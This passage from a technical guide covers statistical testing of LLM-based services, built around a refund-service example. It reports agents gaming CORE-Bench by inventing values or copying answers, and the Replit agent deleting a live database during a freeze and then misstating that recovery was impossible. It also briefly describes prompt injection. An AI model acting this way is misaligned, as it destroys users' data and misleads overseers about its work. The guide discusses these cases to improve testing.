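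Since only disagreements count, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping cases whose results rarely change. They ran a set of 12,032 questions ten times and found 5,604 that the model always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions still contained 89% of the disagreements caused by one form of compression and 86% of those caused by another. The refund shop should remove stable cases only from quick checks of the same prompt and model under new serving conditions, because a bug that drops the item's price from the prompt could break cases that had never failed before.

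When each case has several runs, a developer can compare the number of successes per case. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls. They also used McNemar's test to compare how many tasks an agent solved in all three runs. When they clarified the instructions for Kimi 2.5, successes per task rose significantly, but the number of tasks solved in all three runs did not change significantly. McNemar's test did not count improvements from one success to two.

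Pairing and repeats together can detect smaller differences than either can alone. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that with separate samples and one run per problem, two models must differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeats reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

A biased model grader can make any of these tests give a wrong result. Arawjo found that tests on raw grader scores gave too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the grader agreed almost perfectly with people.

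### Stopping early

Many services are so clearly good or bad that a developer could tell before finishing 200 runs. However, checking an ordinary interval after every batch and stopping at the first favourable result makes a wrong verdict more likely. If a test has a 5% error rate and the developer checks it at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. *CELEUS* (2026) warns of the same problem with intervals for language models. The three-valued verdict is also affected if the developer responds to "not enough evidence" by adding runs and checking again.

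Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every run. Suppose the shop is happy with a true pass rate of 90% and unhappy with 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a 90% service and a 10% chance of accepting an 80% one. The harness keeps a running total, starting at zero:

1. After a pass, add ln(0.80/0.90), which is −0.118. After a failure, add ln(0.20/0.10), which is 0.693.
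2. If the total is −2.25 or lower, accept the service. This limit is ln(0.10/0.95).
3. If the total is 2.89 or higher, reject it. This limit is ln(0.90/0.05).
4. Otherwise, run the service again.

Twenty straight passes bring the total to −2.36, so the harness accepts the service. Five straight failures bring it to 3.47, so the harness rejects it. Each failure cancels out about six passes. With one failure, the service needs 25 passes to be accepted.

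The sequential test needs about 54 runs on average, whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs 102. No other test with these error rates needs fewer runs on average at either pass rate. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 and 34 runs for the sequential test and 109 for the fixed one, but these figures don't follow from his formulas.

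Testing a service between those rates takes longer. At a true rate of about 85%, the test needs about 80 runs on average, and it accepts the service slightly more than half the time. Some tests run far longer than average, so the shop should set a maximum, perhaps 200 runs, and return "not enough evidence" if the total hasn't reached a limit by then.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to pass. The harness should therefore draw a new input at random for each run. Otherwise, if the case file begins with 20 easy complaints, the service may pass before it receives a difficult one.

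Wald's test gives a verdict but no reliable interval for the pass rate. A developer who needs an interval can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed for repeated checking. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all the intervals in the series contain the true value with the stated probability, so the current interval remains valid whenever the developer stops. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones after the same number of runs.

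*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine trials, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs without changing any score by more than 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings depend on how many runs were originally planned, and ten per item is generous.

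When the measured success rate falls below 1%, the software also treats the interval as five times wider, so testing continues for longer. This safeguard protects against missing a rare success, such as a model's occasional ability to do something dangerous. The refund shop's rare events are failures, so if it records correct refunds as successes, a rate of 99.5% won't trigger the safeguard. To trigger it, the shop could instead score each overpayment as 1 and everything else as 0.

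### Many tests at once

Suppose the shop has 200 cases, and each passes 99% of the time. If the harness runs each case once and every case must pass, the suite has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of passing. The team would see the suite fail on most days and soon learn to ignore it.

The harness can count failures across the suite instead. This service produces two failures on average and produces six or more less than 2% of the time, so a limit of five would rarely raise a false alarm. Some failures, such as an overpayment, may still need a separate limit.

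Regression tests accumulate false alarms too. If a shop divides its traffic into 20 groups and tests each for a drop at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when nothing has changed. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces this to at most 5%. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose four groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. The limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two count as regressions, whereas the third would also count without the correction.

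The correction makes real regressions in a single group harder to detect. Combining the groups into one paired test works better when a change harms all of them slightly, but it can miss a fall in just one. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the group with the strongest evidence of a fall. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost only 0.11 points overall, the combined test gave a p-value of 0.21. The test of the worst group gave 0.014, after adjusting for the selection of that group from several.

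Under Bhardwaj's rule, a suite fails if any scenario fails and passes only if every scenario passes. Holm–Bonferroni limits false failures but doesn't make a pass easier to reach. If each of 50 scenarios has enough runs for a 90% chance of a pass verdict, all 50 pass only 0.5% of the time. The shop can avoid this by basing the verdict on a few requirements chosen before the test, such as the overall pass rate, the overpayment rate and the pass rate for high-value orders, and using the remaining results to find the causes of failures.

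### Rerunning until a pass

Many teams rerun a failed test and accept it if a later attempt passes. In ordinary software this can be a reasonable response to a lost network connection. With a language model, a test that allows three attempts measures pass@3 instead of the pass rate:

| True pass rate | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

If a test passes when at least one of three runs is correct, a service that gets half its refunds wrong passes seven times in eight. If the service's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the number of wrong refunds doubles, but the test's pass rate falls by less than one percentage point.

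When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry a failed task up to five times, without telling them what had gone wrong, Kimi 2.5's success rate rose from 51% to 62%.

A harness can safely repeat a run that produced no result, for example because the network failed before the request reached the model. The team should define these exceptions before the test and count how often they occur. A timeout caused by the model's long reasoning is a failure of the service, since a customer would have been waiting for the reply.

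## Testing the harness and running it on every change

Extra runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a faulty check. If someone enters £80 as the expected refund for the damaged lamp, a service that correctly pays £30 fails all 200 runs, and the confidence interval is narrow but wrong. The shop therefore needs to test the harness before using it to approve or block a release.

### Faulty answer keys

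Such faults are common even in widely used benchmarks. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the customer service benchmark τ-bench. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page about those tasks lists incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions.

In one task, the airline's policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted neither, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

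Agents scored significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50, and their stated confidence matched their results better. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that fails a task with a wrong key every time is already consistent.

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real faults in Python software, and a set of tests checks each fix. OpenAI built the set of problems in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required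 particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct fixes that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure.

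An audit of failures can't find a check that passes bad outputs, so somebody has to read the successes too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One depended on a parameter that its description didn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists shortcuts that agents took on CORE-Bench, where they are supposed to reproduce results by running code. One agent typed invented values into a file after the script failed, and another found the answer in a public copy of the benchmark. A grader that compares only the final number can't distinguish a copied answer from a computed one.

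### Reading a sample by hand

A developer can start by reading a random sample of perhaps 30 failed runs and 30 passed runs in full, alongside the refund policy.

For each failure, the developer decides whether the service or the case is at fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) provides a rubric for checking whether the answer key in a failed τ-bench run contradicts the written policy, is stricter than the policy, or depends on data that the tools didn't return. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric, and the paper compares their results with two manual audits. A shop could use a model in the same way to sort hundreds of failures, with a person confirming each case before anyone changes its answer.

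For each pass, the developer checks that the service treated the customer correctly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes an agent that refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions allowed $100, an error found by automated analysis of the logs. The wording matters too, since a service can pay the right £30 and still misstate the customer's rights. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) audits what an agent did separately from what it told the user about the policy. Even if all 30 passes are correct, up to about 10% of the harness's passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

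A case that the service never solves may be hard, or its expected answer may be wrong. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), another customer service benchmark, a person tried some of the tasks that every model had failed in every run, and completed them. A manual review of all 580 tasks also found that 101 needed correcting.

When time is short, the developer should focus on the steps that change something, such as payments. These made up only 14% to 18% of the steps on τ-bench, but Cuadron and colleagues found that each extra or missing one cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the type of task. An extra or missing lookup cut the odds by at most 19%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because τ-bench grades the final state of the database.

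### Feeding in known outputs

The developer can also bypass the service and give the harness outputs whose correct verdict is already known. Suppose the shop collects 50 good and 50 bad replies and gets these results (the figures in this table and the next are invented):

| Reply | Number | Accepted by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the usual wording | 30 | 30 |
| Correct, in unusual wording | 20 | 16 |
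| Wrong amount | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong decision | 10 | 0 |
| Right amount, but the reason promises something extra | 20 | 9 |

The harness rejects four of the 50 good replies and accepts nine of the 50 bad ones. All 13 errors come from the check on the reason, so the developer knows what to repair. (For a model grader, this exercise is the calibration described earlier.)

Each bad reply should contain only one fault. If a reply had the wrong amount and also promised a free replacement, the amount check would reject it, and the developer wouldn't notice if the check on promises had missed the promise.

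### Planting faults

Known outputs test the checks, but they can't show whether the test cases would expose a faulty service. To find out, the developer breaks a copy of the service and runs the harness on it. Bhardwaj lists 12 ways to do this by altering the prompt, tools, model or context. They include deleting an instruction, giving a tool a misleading description, switching to an older model and cutting the input short.

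Suppose the unchanged refund service passes 190 of 200 runs, and the harness raises an alarm if a new version is significantly worse:

| Change to the service | Passes out of 200 | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule that limits refunds to damaged items | 112 | Yes |
| Make the order lookup return the order total as the item's price | 74 | Yes |
| Switch to a smaller model | 176 | Yes |
| Delete the 30-day limit | 188 | No |
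| Cut customers' messages off after 300 characters | 187 | No |
| Replace "purchase" with "order" in the prompt | 191 | No (correctly) |

The harness catches three of the five faults. The two it misses are serious for the customers they affect, but the case set contains too few old orders and long messages for these faults to change the total much. The developer should add cases of both kinds and report their results separately.

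The change of wording is a control, because a harness that flags it is too sensitive. Bhardwaj agrees that a well-designed agent should tolerate synonyms. But he also counts a fault as caught if the outputs or actions change significantly, even when the pass rate stays the same. That definition helps find unexpected side effects, but a release rule based on it would block harmless edits.

One trial of each fault isn't conclusive, because with separate samples of 200 messages, the harness would detect a fall from 95% to 88% only about four times in five.

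Bhardwaj argues that a test suite that catches planted faults will probably catch real ones, on the assumption that complex faults are linked to simple ones. Results for agents' ordinary code suggest some caution. The test generator built by Xiong and colleagues improved detection of planted faults far more than its rivals did, but it caught only 43 of 250 real bugs from the agents' histories, and the best rival caught two. The shop should therefore also reintroduce faults it has actually had.

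*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every high-risk action have a test that fails if someone removes its safeguard. In the refund service, a developer could check this by deleting the code that sends refunds above £40 to a person for review and confirming that a test fails.

### A schedule of tests

Running the full set on every change would be slow and expensive, so the shop can match the tests to the risk:

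| When | What runs | Calls to the service's model |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Exact tests with scripted replies, and type checks on recorded replies | 0 |
| Before merging a change to the prompt, model or tools | 40 cases, five times each | 200 |
| Before a release | 400 messages once, 40 of them four more times, and 50 boundary cases once | 610 |
| After a release | Type and range checks on every live reply, and a daily sample for review | 0 extra |

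The 200 runs before merging will detect only large falls, such as the one the broken order lookup caused. The release set is larger so that it can detect smaller ones. Huo and colleagues advise running complete workflows before release in a staging environment, a copy of the production system that real customers don't use. There the harness can check database records and payments as well as the reply.

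The cost depends mainly on the length of each run. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But his own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about three cents each. The shop's 610 release runs would cost about $18 at that price, or $6,100 at $10 each. A shop with expensive runs can use a sequential test, and can skip the model runs when a change affects neither the model's input nor the handling of its replies.

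Planting faults multiplies the number of runs, because every faulty version needs its own set. The six changes in the table above take 1,200 runs. The shop could repeat the exercise every few months and whenever it rewrites its checks.

### Replaying recorded responses

A replay test runs the current code on saved replies from the real model. It has the same advantages as a test with scripted replies, and it also includes oddities that a programmer might not think to script. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines recorded traces of an agent's actions, fake model replies and automatic assertions. Its case studies suggest that this combination makes the causes of failures quicker to find, but the evaluation is qualitative and has no comparison group.

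Suppose a programmer changes the parser so that it reads "£1,200" as 1.2. Replaying last month's replies reveals the mistake in seconds. Replay also works for changes to the checks, because the programmer can run a new grader on old outputs that people have already labelled.

A recording can't show how the model would respond to a different input. If a developer deletes the 30-day limit from the prompt, the replay still returns the old prompt's replies, and every test passes. Replay also misses a provider's changes to the model. With an agent that takes several steps, the recording becomes useless as soon as the new code makes a request that the old code didn't.

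A simple precaution is to store each reply with a fingerprint of the complete request, including the prompt, tool descriptions and model name. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the harness should mark the recording as out of date and require a new run.

Bhardwaj reports savings of up to 100% from testing on recorded traces, and he counts evaluating planted faults among the tests that need no new model calls. But evaluating a planted fault does need new calls unless someone has already recorded the faulty version, since traces of a working service don't show how the model responds to a damaged prompt.

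### Fixed baselines

Developers should compare each new version with the last release as well as with the previous edit. Ten edits that each lower the pass rate by half a percentage point would probably all go unnoticed, but together they would lower it by five points.

Stored results for the last release can go out of date if the provider changes the model, so the shop should rerun the old version alongside the new one before a release. If the old version scored 95% in March and scores 91% today, the new prompt didn't cause that drop.

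Small differences are particularly hard to measure when a model does the grading. At Airbnb, the real differences between versions were often 1% to 3%. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht reports that Airbnb's model grader drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data. Models also wrote the reference answers, and about three quarters of these came out differently each time. A 2% rise could therefore mean that the service had improved, the grader had become more lenient, or the references had changed.

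Airbnb's harness stores results instead of regenerating them. It saves each reference answer under its input and the settings that produced it. It saves each grade under the input, the output, the grader's configuration and the metric, and reuses the grade when the same combination recurs. This removes a lot of variation, because more than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical.

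With stored grades, identical replies always get the same verdict. Suppose two versions answer 1,000 messages and give identical replies to 600 of them. Without stored grades, if the grader changes its verdict on 4% of replies when it grades them again, about 24 of the identical pairs will receive conflicting verdicts. Those conflicts alone typically shift the difference between the two pass rates by about half a percentage point.

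Stored grades are more repeatable but no more accurate. If the grader wrongly passes a reply the first time, the harness will repeat the mistake until someone changes the configuration. Storage also doesn't reduce the random variation in the other 400 pairs. Airbnb therefore checks whether a result holds with a different grader, and Saberidokht would not release a version based on a significant difference that reverses with another grader. The article gives no figure for the smallest change that Airbnb can now detect.

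A provider might also update the grader's model without changing its name, and the harness would then keep using grades stored from the old version. Regrading a few human-labelled outputs every week, with storage turned off, would reveal the update.

Airbnb also sends a small set of inputs through the entire production system for every release candidate. The set covers the busiest kinds of traffic, rare languages and regions, and past incidents. Airbnb had already tested each component separately, but the combined system could still fail in unexpected ways, such as when an early processing step cut off a field that the model needed.

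### Drift alerts

After a release, the shop doesn't know the correct answer to each live request, but it can monitor figures that should stay fairly stable. These include the share of replies that fail a type check, the share of customers passed to a person, and the average refund. Huo and colleagues also recommend setting alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and having experts regularly review a sample of runs. When a customer reports a mistake, the shop should link the complaint to the stored run.

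Suppose the service receives 500 requests a day and normally passes 8% of them to a person. The daily share has a standard error of 1.2 points, so an alert set three standard errors above normal goes off at 11.6%. This catches a sudden jump, but if the true share rises to only 9%, the alert takes an average of about seven weeks to go off.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner. Each day, the software subtracts 8.5 percentage points from that day's share and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total falls below zero. With an alert set at a total of five percentage points, this method detects a rise to 9% in about ten days on average and gives a false alarm about twice a year.

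After an alert, the developer should rerun the stored cases on the live version to help find the cause. If their pass rate has fallen, the model, the code or the data has probably changed. If it hasn't fallen, customers may be sending different kinds of requests, and the developer may need to add cases that cover them.

### Overriding a failed gate

A release gate turns the test results into a decision. Bhardwaj's version releases the software if the suite passes and covers enough of the agent's behaviour, and blocks it if the suite fails. If the evidence is inconclusive or the coverage is too low, a person decides.

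Some failures should block a release regardless of the average score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint, because an average can hide a rare but catastrophic failure. The shop could likewise block any release that increases overpayments, even if the overall pass rate improves.

A team will sometimes have good reason to override the gate, because the harness may be wrong or the current version may have a worse fault than its replacement. The decision should belong to someone responsible for the losses, such as the head of customer refunds, and never to the developer who made the change. Whoever decides should read the failed runs and record the reason. If a test case is wrong, the team should correct it and rerun both versions, because correcting it for the new version alone would bias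 the comparison. A team that overrides half its failed gates should repair the harness or change the threshold.

The shop also needs a quick way to undo a bad release. Airbnb first releases small model patches to a limited share of traffic, called a canary release, and automatically restores the previous version if something goes wrong.

### What open-source projects test

Dai and colleagues examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (endorsements from users) on GitHub. They found conventional tests in 87.3% of the projects, security or safety tests in 60.5%, and an evaluation, benchmark or simulated attack in 49.7%.

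Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. A prompt injection is text containing instructions meant to take control of the model that reads it, such as a customer's message telling the refund service to ignore the policy and pay £500. Among the projects where untrusted text could influence an action, 97.8% had no such test. These figures don't measure how well the tests work, and they may miss evaluations that teams keep private.

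In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected tests from 39 frameworks and 439 applications. They classified a sample by hand, including 382 of the 110,891 tests from applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went into the part where the model plans its actions, and only about 1% of tests covered prompts.

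Methods designed for varying outputs, such as evaluation with DeepEval, appeared in only about 1% of tests. Developers more often adapted familiar techniques, such as checking that an expected item appears somewhere in the output.

The two studies are compatible, because a project can have one evaluation and a thousand ordinary tests. Counting tests also understates the effort spent on evaluation, since one evaluation may involve hundreds of runs. But neglecting to test prompts is a real weakness, because one edit to a prompt can affect every reply.

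### Tools for repeated runs

Existing tools differ in how they handle repeated runs. Bhardwaj describes DeepEval as a set of quality measures, such as relevance and the rate of invented facts, and promptfoo as a tool for testing prompts with assertions. He says neither has a formal method for detecting regressions between versions. Agentrial, the tool he considers closest to his own, runs an agent several times, calculates Wilson intervals, compares versions with a significance test and uses CUSUM to detect drift. Bhardwaj wrote a competing tool and these products change quickly, so a developer should check the current documentation before choosing one.

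The developer should also find out how a tool combines repeated runs, because "three repeats" can mean several things. A scripted service that gives two good replies and one bad one will show this in a few minutes:

| How the tool combines three runs | Two good, one bad | One good, two bad |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 67% | 33% |
| All must pass | Fail | Fail |
| Majority | Pass | Fail |
| Any one may pass | Pass | Pass |

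This works for any tool that can call a custom service, including Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open evaluation framework. The scripted service should also number its replies. If all three repeats are numbered 1, the tool is reusing a stored reply, and its perfect consistency score doesn't show that the outputs are consistent.

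## Why variable or opaque outputs make operation at scale unsafe

The shop's release tests use 610 runs. If the refund service makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 requests, those runs have only a 6% chance of revealing it. A small shop might go weeks without making that mistake, but a large one would make it several times a day. The argument that such a service is unsafe at scale has four steps:

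1. High volume turns rare faults into frequent ones, and tests of ordinary size can't rule them out.
2. When outputs vary, engineers struggle to reproduce a fault and so to repair it.
3. When a service is opaque, meaning that it gives no evidence for its decisions, hides its reasoning or changes without notice, engineers also struggle to explain a fault or to work out which requests it affects.
4. People can't check every output, because the work grows with the number of requests.

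The argument applies mainly to outputs that take effect immediately, such as payments, and hardly at all to a list of ideas that someone will read and mostly discard.

### Rare faults at high volume

A fault that affects one request in 10,000 occurs about once every three weeks at 500 requests a day, and ten times a day at 100,000 requests a day.

That isn't always a problem. If the fault is a £50 overpayment, the average cost is half a penny per request at any volume, and a shop with 200 times the requests probably has about 200 times the revenue. Volume matters more when a single fault can do serious harm even to a large business. One reply that reveals a customer's medical details to a stranger can start an investigation, however many correct replies surround it. Customers also share what they learn, so if somebody posts a phrase that reliably produces a full refund, the fault will soon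 stop being rare.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that 300 test runs produce no overpayments. If the true overpayment rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For n runs without a failure,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 runs the bound is just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 overpayments in a million requests.

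| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The runs in the last row cost about $9,000 at three cents each and $3 million at $10 each. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the shop would need about 474,000 runs to reach one in 100,000.

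The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. It depends on three assumptions. The inputs must be random draws from real traffic, because 300 runs of the lamp message test only that message. The service must stay the same after the test. The checks must catch every failure. If a model grader rejects only 60% of bad outputs, 300 runs with no detected failures give a bound of 1.7% instead of 1%.

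### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each test input. A message that produced the right refund once might still produce a wrong one in 1% of runs. They call this figure the input's elicitation probability. Much of the risk often comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities, so they study how those highest values grow as the number of inputs rises:

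1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each input in a sample of perhaps 1,000, either by running it many times or by calculating the probability of a particular bad output from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of inputs that score at least as high, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of that share.
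4. Extend the line to a share of one in 100,000 to forecast the score of the worst input in 100,000, then convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which FLEX also uses to set test limits.

As a rough example with two points instead of ten, suppose one message in 100 produces an overpayment in at least 1% of runs, and one in 1,000 does so in at least 3%. Between those points, −ln p falls from 4.61 to 3.51, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.76. If each further tenfold increase in the number of messages has the same effect, the worst message in 10,000 will produce an overpayment in about 7% of runs, and the worst in 100,000 in about 13%.

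Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

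A forecast based on ten inputs can change a lot with a different sample. The study forecast no further than about 1,000 times the size of its test sets, and it assumed that live queries resemble the test queries, which fails when attackers adapt. The method would also take many calls, because GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't return token probabilities and the shop would have to estimate each elicitation probability by running the same message many times. Running 1,000 messages 500 times each takes 500,000 calls, more than the 300,000 clean runs in the table above. Jones and colleagues suggest saving calls by dropping unpromising queries early.

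Since the forecasts are too low about a third of the time, they can't replace an upper bound in a release decision. They are more useful for finding the messages most likely to go wrong, which the developer can then read.

### Faults that are hard to reproduce

If a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 runs of a message, an engineer who replays that message 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 replays. After trying a fix, the engineer needs another 3,000 clean runs to be confident that the fault has become rarer.

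Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults of this kind in the systems that served its Claude models in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Effect | Could a customer's harness have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse replies to some requests | Only near its peak |
| A faulty setting corrupted token generation | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and syntax errors in code | Yes, by checking the alphabet of every live reply |
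| A compiler bug affected token selection | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Perhaps, if it affected enough requests |

The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August spread it further, and at the worst hour it affected 16%. Suppose the fault lowered the pass rate on affected requests from 95% to 70%. At 0.8%, the overall pass rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 207,000 runs before the fault began and as many after. At 16%, the rate would fall by four points, and detecting that would take only about 700 runs before and 700 after.

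An average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go to the same one, so some people got much worse service than the overall figures indicate.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks and had released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug was especially hard to trace because it appeared only with certain batch sizes, and its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

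Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but it withdrew the change there as a precaution. So an operator can sometimes remove a fault without reproducing it, if the previous version is still available. A shop that rents its model can't undo a change on the provider's servers, but it can switch to another model or pass customers to staff. Its stored replies will help it find and repay the people affected.

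### Opaque decisions

A refund service can be opaque because its replies contain no evidence. If it returns only "refund, £80, your claim is approved", a reviewer has to rework the case from the beginning. If the reply must also name the damaged item and the policy clause, code can look up the item, find that its price is £30 and stop the payment.

Hidden reasoning makes errors harder to diagnose. If Claude Opus 5 wrongly refunds £80 and its thinking blocks are empty, an engineer can't tell whether the model misread the price or misunderstood the policy. A summary of the reasoning may suggest a cause, but the engineer should test it by changing the price or the policy and rerunning the case.

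Undisclosed changes weaken every bound on the failure rate, because 300,000 clean runs are evidence only about the system that produced them. Sometimes the provider doesn't know about the change either. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, weeks after the routing fault had begun.

Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the UK public sector, goes too far in claiming that nobody can trust or fix a decision that nobody can explain or interpret. The shop can compare refunds with its policy without knowing how the model reached them, and Anthropic removed a suspected fault on Sonnet 4 that it couldn't reproduce. But without an explanation, the shop can't confine a fault to the orders it affects. If engineers know that the service misreads orders paid for with gift vouchers, they can send those orders to staff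 and let the service handle the rest, instead of treating every order as suspect.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live company database. Its maker, Replit, sells a tool that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using the tool for nine days. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles during a freeze on changes, after Lemkin had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

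Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and the agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. The incident also doesn't show how often such agents delete data, because neither report gives the number of sessions that ended safely.

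A harness could have caught part of the problem. The agent had repeatedly changed code during the freeze, so a few dozen runs with a "change nothing" instruction might well have revealed that it didn't reliably obey. The deletion may have been too rare to show up in those runs. But a developer could have replaced the model with a stand-in that issued a delete command, and checked whether the live records survived. That test needs only one run, and it would have failed because the agent's development work and the live application shared a database.

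Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. But according to Replit's documentation, when a user publishes an application, structural changes to the development database, including deleted tables and columns, also apply to the live one. A developer should therefore also run the stand-in test through the publishing step.

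### The limits of human review

If a person needs two minutes to check each reply to a refund request, checking 500 replies a day takes about 17 hours, which two or three people can manage. At 100,000 a day, the shop would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. If one reply in 10,000 had an error, each reviewer would read for about 330 hours between errors and would probably stop paying close attention. Boban adds that staff who rely on automation may lose the skills they need to check it or to take over when it breaks down.

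Measuring the failure rate is much easier than catching every failure. A random sample of 3,000 replies with no errors puts an upper bound of 0.1% on that rate, whether the service sent 100,000 replies that month or ten million. A small team can therefore track the failure rate of a very large service, but most individual mistakes will still reach customers.

The shop can also direct reviewers to the riskiest requests, such as refunds above £40. Asking the agent how confident it is may help. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence had generally become better at separating successes from failures on customer service tasks, but not on open-ended research tasks. The shop should measure how well confidence separates them on its own cases before relying on it.

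### People make mistakes too

Staff also give different answers to the same complaint and can't always explain them, so the fair comparison is between the service and the process it would replace. *Statement 26* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests such a comparison when no complete specification exists, and lists manual processing as a possible reference system. If clerks overpay on 2% of requests and the service overpays on 1%, automation halves the number of overpayments.

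However, two systems with the same average number of errors can have very different worst cases. Suppose a shop has 50 clerks who each handle 20 requests a day, and each clerk independently has a 2% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, one clerk misreads it and mishandles 20 requests a day. If a single model handles all 1,000 requests and has the same 2% chance of misreading the rule, the average is also 20, but there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 go wrong. Removing the variation between runs doesn't reduce this risk.

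An error that repeats identically is at least easy to find and fix once somebody tests the right kind of case. The damage then depends on how quickly the shop reacts. At 100,000 requests a day, a bad update that takes 30 minutes to notice and stop affects about 2,100 customers.

### Safeguards and better models

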